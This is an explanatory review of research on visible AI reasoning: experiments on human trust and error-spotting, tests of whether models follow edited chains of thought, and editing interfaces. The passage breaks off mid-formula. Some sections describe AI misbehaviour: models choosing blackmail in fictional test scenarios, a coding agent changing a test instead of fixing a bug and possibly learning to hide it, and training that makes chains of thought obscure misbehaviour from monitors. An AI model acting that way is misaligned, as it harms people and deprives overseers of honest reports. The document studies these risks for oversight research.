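People often have knowledge that a model lacks, or can solve problems it gets wrong. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether visible reasoning helps such people. They gave 559 people in the United States ten LSAT-style logic questions (the LSAT is the American law school entrance test). Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once on each question but gave their own answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot would get five right and five wrong.

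| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

All three groups beat the chatbot's score of five, so people contributed something of their own. In the experiment's fairest comparison, between two groups using the same model, summaries significantly raised trust without improving scores.

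The group shown the full chain scored significantly lower than the others, but this could be due to the length of the chain, the model that wrote it or the way it appeared. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full chain of thought, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models got the same number of questions right, but they may have written differently, or one may have made more convincing mistakes. This group also saw the reasoning first and had to press a button to see the final answer.

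Everyone overestimated their score, and the group that saw the full chain did so most, by 2.4 questions compared with 1.7 for people who saw only answers. The groups gave nearly identical estimates, so the difference arose because people who saw the full chain scored lower.

People's confidence on individual questions was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were only five to seven percentage points more confident when right than when wrong, and reading the reasoning didn't significantly change this gap. An overseer who checks only the answers they feel unsure about would therefore miss many mistakes.

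Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot. With the full chain, 35% mainly took its answers or suggestions, and 31% let it guide their thinking. Only 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning, versus 29% with summaries. One participant who worked out an answer first wrote that they kept it if the model's reasoning didn't persuade them.

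People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when using AI were slightly more likely to overestimate their scores. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys like Pyae's, in which chatbot users report their own checking habits.

In Chen, Gao and Liang's *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the correct decision than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the model couldn't see this rating.

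Participants first decided on their own, then saw the model's advice and made a final decision. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw a short or long version of the model's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
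| Improvement in accuracy with the extra information, percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone relied less on the model once they had more information than the model, and their decisions became much more accurate. But people who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led to overtrust, which "crowds out" people's own knowledge.

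The experiment measured agreement with the model, which is reliance rather than belief. The loss was small, at two or three percentage points. Part of it may reflect a benefit of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the model had the same information, and a group that starts from a higher level has less room to improve. The agreement figures are better evidence of a problem, because people who saw reasoning followed the model more often even though they knew it lacked the most important fact.

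These results, like those of the exam experiment, suggest that people benefit most from a model's reasoning when they know little themselves, and least when they have something to add. This is awkward for editing, because a good correction usually depends on the user knowing something the model has missed.

### Do readers notice a flawed step?

People in these experiments mostly judged answers, so the results don't show whether they noticed a particular mistake in the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning itself. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to six simple factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with deliberately flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or uncertainty.

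People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They also trusted the information less when the reasoning was flawed, rating their trust at 3.81 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 when it was sound. So at least some of them noticed the flaws.

Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. In the paper's example, the model is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast. It correctly answers "no" in both versions, but the flawed reasoning places Miami in California. A reader could spot that error and still sensibly accept the answer, so the 86% doesn't measure overreliance or show how many people overlooked the flaw.

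The sentence about certainty affected acceptance slightly more than the flaws in the reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers when the output expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither certainty nor uncertainty, and 84% when it expressed uncertainty. The expressed certainty was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked people to find the faulty step, which is the closest test of what an editor has to do. They recruited fifty people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic or factual questions. The reasoning averaged about four steps. The researchers had planted one error in some examples and left the others correct.

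Researchers compared a plain chain of thought with five other formats. In these, the model answers directly, shows a chain that reached the most common answer in five attempts, makes a plan before carrying it out, splits the problem into smaller questions, or applies a general template.

| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
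| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Chain chosen by vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People can find mistakes in a model's reasoning under favourable conditions. Readers given the plain chain found almost every error and raised few false alarms. Their d′ was about 3.1, compared with 0.6 and 1.2 for the people who edited concepts in emails and bird pictures.

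Several things made the task easier than real oversight. Participants knew they were looking for errors, the reasoning was short, and many of the problems were simple enough for them to solve. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could spot a mistake by comparing versions.

The ranking of the formats is less certain than the overall success at spotting errors. Each person judged each format only once, so each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between flawed and correct reasoning. If about half of the reasoning was correct, the lowest and highest rates of false alarms differ by only three or four judgements. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, smaller questions and the general template. The plain chain had none of these errors, which may have been harder to find than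 the others.

Still, people's preferences were a poor guide to which format worked best. They most liked the plan followed by a solution, but located only 57% of the errors with it. More people thought errors were easy to locate with smaller questions than with the plain chain, although people did slightly better in the test with the plain chain.

Participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone editing the reasoning needs to know which steps matter as well as which are wrong, especially in a long chain with several mistakes.

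Long reasoning chains often include attempts that the model later abandons. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced the links between steps and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer. Finding an error in such a chain is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A reader who rejected every answer after finding one bad step would reject many right ones.

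### Why does visible reasoning persuade people?

Researchers have suggested that a model's reasoning persuades people because it is long, because it reads smoothly, or because people anchor on the model's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. Only some of the experiments separate these causes.

Chen and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes a model's advice more persuasive. Their long version contained three lines of reasoning that led to the advice, and the short version contained only the first. People agreed with the model about equally often in both cases.

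Length may still make errors harder to find. One participant in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues called the model's responses "so incredibly long", and another asked it to "dumb it down". *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) argues that long blocks of text make checking slower and less accurate, and tests interactive alternatives. A reader who gives up halfway through the reasoning can miss a mistake even if they don't find the reasoning especially convincing.

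Anchoring on the answer can't fully explain the results of the hiring experiment. Everyone made their own decision before seeing the model's advice, and the group that wasn't shown the reasoning saw the advice too, so something about the reasoning must have made people agree more often. Anchoring may still have played a part, because the reasoning may have strengthened the advice's influence.

Fernandes and colleagues hid the final answer from one group until its members had seen the full chain of reasoning. That group scored lowest, even though the delay should have encouraged people to think for themselves. Hiding the answer may not prevent anchoring, since a chain often makes its conclusion obvious before the end.

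The fluency explanation is that people mistake easy-to-follow reasoning for correct reasoning, or for their own understanding of the problem. Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of this in participants' ratings. People who saw reasoning rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting, and those who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate their scores more. Trust no longer predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for these ratings.

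This fits the fluency explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't vary how smoothly the reasoning read, and excitement isn't the same as fluency. People gave their ratings after answering all the questions, so those who thought they had done well may have rated the chatbot more highly. Trust and excitement were also closely related, which makes their effects hard to separate.

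Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. A single sentence expressing certainty or doubt changed how often people accepted an answer, although it added no facts about the question. So a confident tone can persuade people, but tone is only one part of fluency. A direct test would keep the steps and length the same and vary only how polished the wording is. Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

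The reasoning may also persuade people because it is one-sided. In the exam experiment, people accepted 58% of wrong answers when they read a defence of the answer and 47% when they read arguments for and against it. The same model wrote both kinds of explanation, so the comparison is fairly direct. But each group had only 25 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

Whether people spot errors depends on their effort as well as the text. In the review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Conti (2026) finds that explanations may make systems more acceptable but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias, while greater effort to verify does reduce complacency. This may help explain why the error-finding test had much better results than the others. Lim and colleagues asked readers to name the faulty step, so they had to examine the reasoning, whereas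 people who only need an answer can accept the model's without checking how it got there.

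## Does a language model follow an edited chain of thought?

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a language model can bypass a correction because it still has access to the question. Suppose a chain of thought concludes that a room has 40 square metres of wall to paint, and the user changes this to 34 because the model did not subtract the windows. The model reads both the question and the edited chain, so it may use the 34, or it may recalculate the area from the measurements in the question and base its answer on 40.

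Whether an edit works depends on causal faithfulness, which is how far the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Researchers test this by changing the chain, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes to what the new chain implies. Reading the chain isn't enough, because a model can write a sensible chain but reach its answer in another way, such as by remembering it.

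Many of these tests put a mistake into the chain. A model that ignores the mistake scores lower on faithfulness, but it would protect a user who had made a bad edit. Since an overseer wants the model to follow good edits and ignore bad ones, a faithfulness score is only a rough guide to how useful editing would be.

### Edits with only one right result

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. They chose four tasks in which the model first fills in a structure, and a fixed rule then determines the answer:

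- In chemistry grading, the model marks the items of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
- In fact-checking, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and these settle the verdict.
- In table checking, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table, and the result of the query is the verdict.
- In code prediction, it lists the value of each variable as a short program runs, and these values determine the output.

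If the model had filled in the structure correctly, the researchers changed it to imply a different answer. If the model had made a mistake, they corrected it. They then presented the edited structure as the start of the model's own reply and ended it with words such as "Final grade", so that the model could write only the answer.

The model Qwen3-8B graded a student's response to a chemistry question about why each further electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. It correctly marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those seven items to false, the model changed the grade to 6.

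Somov and colleagues used two main measures:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ_i 1{C(m_i) = y_i}

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ_i 1{C(m_i) = y_i and C(m_i′) = y_i′}

Here m_i is the structure the model wrote for item i, y_i is its answer, and C(m_i) is the answer that the structure implies. Primes mark the edited structure and the new answer. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of items. F_ID is the share of answers that match the model's own structure, while F_Strong includes only the cases where the new answer also matches the edited structure. The silicon example counts towards both.

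| Average of the 12 models | Answer matched before the edit (F_ID) | Answer matched after the edit | Both (F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code prediction | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues report that consistency fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks once edits also had to take effect. The drops in the table differ slightly because it averages all 12 models, while the paper's own averages seem to leave out the largest. The drop was smaller for table checking, where the models' answers seldom matched their queries in the first place.

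Part of this drop comes from requiring two matches instead of one. Suppose a model always works from the rubric but counts the true items correctly only 70% of the time. If its errors are random, it will count correctly both times in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, so its score will fall by 21 points even though it never ignored an edit. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem and shows that edits made little difference to consistency in grading, lowered it by about 15 points in fact-checking and 16 in code prediction, and raised it in table checking.

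The paper's second silicon example shows why F_Strong can be too strict. The model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. (The paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6, despite the four true items.) When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model answered 2. A teacher who had made that correction would have got the right grade, yet the case fails F_Strong because the first grade didn't match the first rubric. The middle column, which is the most useful for someone editing a structure, shows that the models followed between 30% and 58% of edits on average, depending on the task.

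### Repairs, damage and shortcuts

For the most part, the models followed edits that damaged a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. The difference was clearest in grading and table checking, and smallest in fact-checking. This pattern is bad for oversight because it makes q (the chance that the output follows the damage) larger than p (the chance that it follows the repair) in the formula from the first section. People then have to be better at telling wrong steps from right ones before editing helps. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could repair only structures that the model had got wrong, and these probably came from harder items.

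A model may fail to follow an edit because it miscalculates, or because it doesn't use the structure at all. To separate these causes, Somov and colleagues gave eight models an external tool. Each model copied the structure into a request to a small program, which calculated the answer. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below three points in most cases. The main exceptions were small models, some of which had trouble copying the rubric correctly.

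Somov and colleagues conclude that difficulty with the calculation caused most of the failures. This is plausible because the models had to count items or run a query without writing anything down. The researchers had also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before answering.

Somov and colleagues explain the failures on code differently. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model should record an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, the record implies an output of 14, but a model that works through the function again will still answer 8. The largest Qwen model's answers matched its own record 74% of the time, but it followed only 17% of edits. When the larger Qwen models had to pass the edited record to the tool, they mostly followed the edits.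 The researchers therefore think these models had been bypassing the record and computing the output directly from the code.

Even without any edits, the tool lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% in table checking, from 59% to 50% in fact-checking and from 40% to 30% in code prediction. It barely changed accuracy in grading. Accuracy probably fell because the program uses whatever structure it receives, whereas a model can sometimes reach the right answer despite a faulty structure. Some models may also have written invalid requests. Such a tool gives users more control but also leaves them more errors to correct.

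### Can instructions or training help?

Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have changed the structure, and that they should trust it over the original material. The most forceful version of this instruction called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". It raised the average F_Strong by about three points in grading and six in fact-checking, and made little difference to most models on the other two tasks. The effect varied widely between models. In fact-checking, Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%.

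Training had larger but uneven effects. The researchers trained two models to prefer replies that followed an edit over replies that kept the original answer. For Qwen3-8B, F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% in grading but went from 31% to 29% in fact-checking, even though its accuracy on that task rose from 63% to 92%, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming easier to correct. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 points in code prediction and no more than three on any other task.

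Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained three small models to depend more on their written steps. Their software replaced one step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and calculated

score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

where p(a | q, r) is the probability of the original answer a given the question q and the chain r, and r′ is the chain with the replaced step. A score of 0.7 means that the replacement made the original answer about half as likely. The researchers then trained the models on chains that the replacement had disrupted.

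On a set of arithmetic word problems, replacing a step in Qwen3-8B's reasoning typically made its original answer 1.8 times less likely before training and 3.8 times less likely after it (average scores of 0.58 and 1.33). Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same problems fell from 50% to 41%, a drop larger than their margins of error.

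The score is also an imperfect guide to editing because it is high when an irrelevant fact misleads the model. Training on the score therefore makes the chain matter more, but doesn't show that the model would make good use of a sensible correction.

### Models that reason at length

Leading models now write long chains of thought before they answer. This gives them room to carry out a calculation that an edit calls for, but also more chances to undo the edit. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas including mathematics, code and law. They put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. They analysed only cases where the argument contradicted the position the model had taken on its own.

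For Han and colleagues, a model was faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

1. Its original reasoning and answer were consistent.
2. Its new reasoning and answer were also consistent, or it pointed out the flaw when it changed position.
3. The flawed argument changed the position of either its later reasoning or its answer.

The models failed this test 49.7% of the time. They usually failed the second condition, for example by dropping the flawed argument without comment and giving the original answer. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

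By the paper's definition, a model also fails if it openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because its position hasn't changed. An overseer can learn from an open objection that the edit had no effect and why, but a silent correction leaves an edited chain on the screen that no longer has anything to do with the answer.

Results varied widely by model and subject. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in 28%. Average faithfulness was 70% for legal questions but 28% for mathematics and 24% for code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must fix any error in mathematics or code before it can finish, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments.

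The source of an edit may matter as well as its content. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They tried to prevent this by inserting sentences into the model's chain of thought, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and obtained others by having the model continue its own chain many times and picking a continuation with the meaning they wanted.

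In the blackmail scenario, 65% of the handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the next 128 characters, compared with 67% of the model's own sentences. Yet the handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while some of the model's own reduced blackmail by up to 100%. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon returned to their earlier course. This is discouraging for editing, because users write their corrections by hand. But the experiment tested a decision about whether to take a harmful action, and a model may treat a corrected fact or sum differently.

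Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea either. Macar and colleagues found that a model could write much the same sentence later in the chain. Sentences that set out a plan were especially hard to eliminate, but eliminating them had a large effect on the decision.

Some deletions do help. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), researchers used a language model to find failed attempts in other models' chains, removed one attempt from each chain, and sampled eight continuations of each edited chain. Accuracy improved, which suggests that a failed attempt can influence later steps even after the model has abandoned it. So although *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in long chains have no connection to the final answer, an abandoned error may still affect what the model tries next without any visible link between the steps.

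When models resist edits, they don't seem to do so because they detect tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the chains of four recent open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models did no better than chance at telling whether a chain had been edited, and usually only slightly better than chance when warned that it might have been. In many cases they couldn't reliably tell that the second half of the chain was missing. They did better when they knew that the chain contained an irrelevant sentence and had to locate it, succeeding 43% to 90% of the time.

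Researchers can also edit a description of the model's internal state instead of its chain of thought. In *VERS* (2026), software describes this state in words, and researchers change the description. The software then converts both versions back into numbers and adds the difference to the model's state. An edit meant to introduce doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 9% to 35%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 7%. The test didn't measure whether the final answer improved, and the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

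### When a model can find the answer another way

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent that used GPT-4o and let the agent continue. A second model judged whether the new final answer meant the same as the original. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans don't cause global warming, but its answer barely changed. Khanzadeh calls this kind of reasoning "theater", but most users would be glad that the agent had rejected a false premise.

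The size of this experiment is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but refers in the discussion to 30 chains, which are too few to produce the percentages reported for the three subjects.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on invented names and facts so that it could not already know the answers. The model had to follow two to six facts from one name to another. The researchers then replaced a name in its chain of thought and let it continue. In 88.2% of cases, it reached exactly the answer that the new name implied.

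They also ran a stricter test, leaving the text alone and replacing the model's internal activity at the point where it had written the name. This changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's own computation depends on its written steps. That conclusion matters to someone who only reads the chain, but the 88.2% from text edits is the relevant figure for someone who edits it.

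| | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 12 reasoning models | Put a flawed argument at the start of the thinking | Models failed the faithfulness test in 49.7% of cases |
| Khanzadeh, GPT-4o agent | Reversed the first step | Answer stayed the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Qwen3-4B | Replaced one invented name with another | Answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases |

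These results differ partly because the researchers used different measures, but they also suggest that models follow edits most reliably when they can't reach the answer another way. The GPT-4o agent could recall facts about the climate but had to work out the mathematics. The reasoning models that Han and colleagues tested often didn't follow flawed mathematics, perhaps because they could solve the problem again as they continued. If this explanation is right, an edit should work best when it supplies something the model can't know or easily work out, such as a patient's allergy that the question doesn't mention.

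How much a step affects the answer also depends on its position in the chain. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put errors into single steps written by three older, smaller models. Errors affected the answer most when they were 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and errors in later steps had little effect. On one logic task, a model called Gemma was right 99% of the time and became more confident in the right answer when the researchers corrupted its reasoning.

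### What users of leading products can edit

These experiments require access to the full chain of thought, which users of the leading products don't have. OpenAI doesn't reveal its model's raw reasoning but can provide a summary, according to *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from when GPT-5.5 was its recommended model. Anthropic likewise tells developers that they see only a summary of Claude's thinking, never the raw chain of thought. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* explains that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary. For some newer models, developers have to request even the summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

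The companies pass the full reasoning back to the model in some situations, such as when it continues after using a tool, but only in encrypted form. Anthropic tells developers to return the encrypted copy unchanged. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that this copy is also used to verify that Claude generated the thinking. Editing the summary therefore doesn't change the reasoning itself. In the ordinary conversation shown in OpenAI's guide, the system discards the reasoning after each turn, so no earlier chain remains to correct.

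An edited summary would work like a new instruction sent in a normal message. If a user changes the summary to subtract the windows and sends it back, the model may well subtract them. But it will write a new chain, which the user again can't read in full. When Han and colleagues gave closed models flawed reasoning in a separate message, the models often treated it as something the user had said rather than as their own thinking.

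A summary could also leave out the faulty step, leaving the user nothing to correct. People who want to edit the full chain of thought can use an open model. Napa and colleagues point out that the leading closed models don't let outsiders fill in the chain, so the evidence on whether edits work also comes mainly from open models.

### If edits become training data

A company that let people edit chains would collect many examples of faulty steps and their corrections. It could train a model to write chains like the corrected ones, or reward it for chains that users leave unedited. Either method could improve the reasoning but also make it less honest.

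Suppose a coding agent writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll change the test instead," and the user deletes the sentence. Training on that edit might teach the agent to fix the bug, or it might teach the agent to change the test without saying so, which would leave the next user with no warning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that training that rewards only correct answers puts little pressure on a model to make its chain of thought look good. Training directly on the chain adds that pressure, and may make the chain a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also warn that new training procedures or data sources could make misbehaviour harder to detect from a chain.

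Training only the answers doesn't remove the risk, because the same model writes both the answer and the chain. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a test of whether penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its final output also made the word rarer in its chain, and its title indicates that this can happen. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that chains can become harder to monitor when the reward doesn't match what the developers want. So training a model to give answers that follow edits, as Somov and colleagues did, could also affect what it writes in its chain.

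The training method seems to matter. Han and colleagues compared two small models at different stages of training. Learning from written examples barely changed MiMo-7B's faithfulness score, from 59% to 60%, but adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format, lowered it to 46%. Olmo-3-7B's score fell from 66% to 61% and then to 51% over the same stages. Using corrected chains as examples may therefore harm faithfulness less than using edits as rewards, but this is only a guess because these models didn't learn from users' edits.

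Korbak, Carroll and colleagues describe OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. Rewarding these models for chains that users don't edit would seem to break that commitment.

Developers have sometimes trained on chains by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of its Claude Mythos model to the system that calculates rewards. The same error affected two earlier models. OpenAI investigated a similar accident and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. A little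 accidental exposure may therefore do limited harm, but a product that learned from its users' edits would train on chains deliberately and continuously.

Developers may also be able to make chains easier to monitor through training, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes. User edits would help with this only if the training rewarded a model for writing questionable steps where people can see them. But when a user deletes a step because it is wrong, the edit signals that the model should not have written it.

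## What happens when people edit chains of thought and agents' plans?

In most tests of whether language models follow edits, researchers or software made the changes. People edited a model's reasoning or an agent's plan in only a few studies. Participants often felt more in control, but many made few changes unless the system asked for them. In the largest study, people's edits sometimes repaired flawed plans but also spoiled good ones.

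### A chain of thought that stops for questions

Hippo, the prototype behind the editable tree in *Interactive Reasoning*, uses two language models. DeepSeek-R1 does the reasoning and GPT-4o organises it, in five steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought about the user's question.
2. GPT-4o divides the text into topics and subtopics, which appear on the screen one after another as boxes in a tree.
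3. GPT-4o marks passages that depend on the user's preferences or circumstances. The tree stops growing at each of these until the user answers or skips the question.
4. The user makes any other changes they like.
5. Hippo sends the original question back to DeepSeek-R1 with the edited text in the place where the model's own thinking would go, and the model writes its answer.

When a user asks where to travel for spring break, the chain of thought may include a guess that their budget is small. GPT-4o can mark that passage, and the user can type in the real figure. An early version of Hippo stopped at every box, but this demanded too much attention.

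When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the boxes it seems to come from. GPT-4o finds these links by comparing meanings. The researchers acknowledge that the links don't show that the text in the box caused the sentence. The links could therefore give a false impression of control.

The researchers had 16 people use Hippo for one everyday dilemma and a plain-text version of the reasoning for another. The dilemmas were whether to step in when parents who value their independence can no longer manage their money, and whether to confront a friend who eats your food without asking. Participants could edit the reasoning in both versions.

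| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain text | Hippo | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, barely |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

People could edit both versions, so being able to edit can't explain why they felt more in control with Hippo. Its layout, buttons and questions are more likely causes. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people added their own words to the plain text, and the rest deleted text or changed nothing.

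Every Hippo user answered questions and added or regenerated something, but they rarely changed the reasoning when Hippo hadn't asked them to. One participant said the reasoning "made a lot of sense, so I do not feel like changing anything".

The average caution rating doesn't show how evenly people were split. With Hippo, seven people became more cautious about the answer, seven became less cautious, and two were neutral. One person who became less cautious said they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback because they had spent longer on the reasoning. That trust is reasonable only if the model used the feedback. It clearly did in some cases, such as when one person described a manipulative friend and received advice about manipulation, but the researchers didn't check this systematically.

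The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether people caught errors. It can't show overtrust either, because someone who has thought hard about a family problem may have good reason to feel more confident about what to do.

### Does editing the reasoning make answers more accurate?

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, used questions that have right answers. Their software draws the chain of thought as a graph. Users can flag a wrong step, delete it and everything that follows from it, or add their own. The model, Llama-2-70B, then continues from the remaining steps.

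In one example, the model has to count the legs on a farm with cows and chickens. It reaches the correct total of 98, but then adds two for the farmer. The user cuts the step about the farmer, and the answer goes back to 98.

The researchers recruited 24 people from a university, most or all with a background in computing. Some used Vis-CoT. Others could read the chain but not change it, so if they disliked an answer they had to ask for a completely new one. The paper reports these accuracy figures:

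| Task | Answer without reasoning | Read-only chain | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 51.4% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions that take several steps | 63.2% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning problems, such as scheduling a conference | 45.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

It is unclear whether all these figures come from real users. Pather and colleagues describe what people did in their sessions, but they don't report how many problems each person attempted, how large the groups were, or whether the differences were significant. They say they used the standard test set of maths problems, which has 1,319 items. At their average of 285 seconds per task, one pass through the set would take about 104 hours, or more than four hours for each of the 24 participants even if all of them had used Vis-CoT. Participants probably saw only a sample, or the researchers obtained some of the figures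 another way.

Even if real users produced every figure, the experiment had no group working without the model, which matters because computing students can usually solve school maths problems without help. The people with the read-only chain also couldn't replace the model's answer with a better one. So the results suggest that competent people do well when they can overrule a weak model, but they don't show that editing its reasoning works better than correcting its answer.

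Average trust was 4.6 out of 5 with Vis-CoT and 2.8 with the read-only chain. Some of the extra trust may be justified if the answers really were more accurate.

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) tested editable reasoning against a much stronger system, ChatGPT 5 Pro. Their software divides the reasoning behind a decision into eight elements, including the goal, the assumptions and the likely consequences. Users can rewrite an element or switch off parts of it before the software generates the next one. Each claim appears beside passages from a source document that support or contradict it.

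Thirteen people made one decision with each system and wrote a rationale for it. Raters who didn't know which system a participant had used gave higher marks to the rationales written with *Criticality*. But the researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the higher marks don't show that the decisions were better. *Criticality* also produces a summary with a recommendation, its trade-offs and links to evidence, so the raters may partly have been rewarding the software's own writing.

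An example in the paper shows why a good rationale isn't enough. Marcus, a student, is choosing a career using a report on the job market. The software has switched off an assumption about how fast people can master technical skills, because the report contradicts it. Marcus switches it back on because he thinks it should reflect his own situation. He may know something that isn't in the report, or he may be thinking wishfully. The finished rationale could be equally persuasive in both cases.

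### Plans for a stricter test

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a workspace for editing a whole conversation instead of a single chain. The workspace keeps each question on a card with the model's answer and any available reasoning. A user who finds a mistaken assumption on an early card could correct it and start a new branch of the conversation from there.

Removing an assumption is hard because later answers may have repeated it. If a travel assistant decides early on that the user can't fly, deleting that sentence won't remove the train journeys from the itinerary it wrote later. The workspace would flag such passages for review. So far, people can only view and navigate conversations in the prototype, and edits that would change what the model does next are still a proposal.

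Conklin and North plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning. The conversations will match across the three conditions and contain both good and bad advice. The researchers will count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, so that a general rise in acceptance isn't mistaken for better oversight.

They also plan to measure calibration with the Brier score, which for a single judgement is

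(p − o)²

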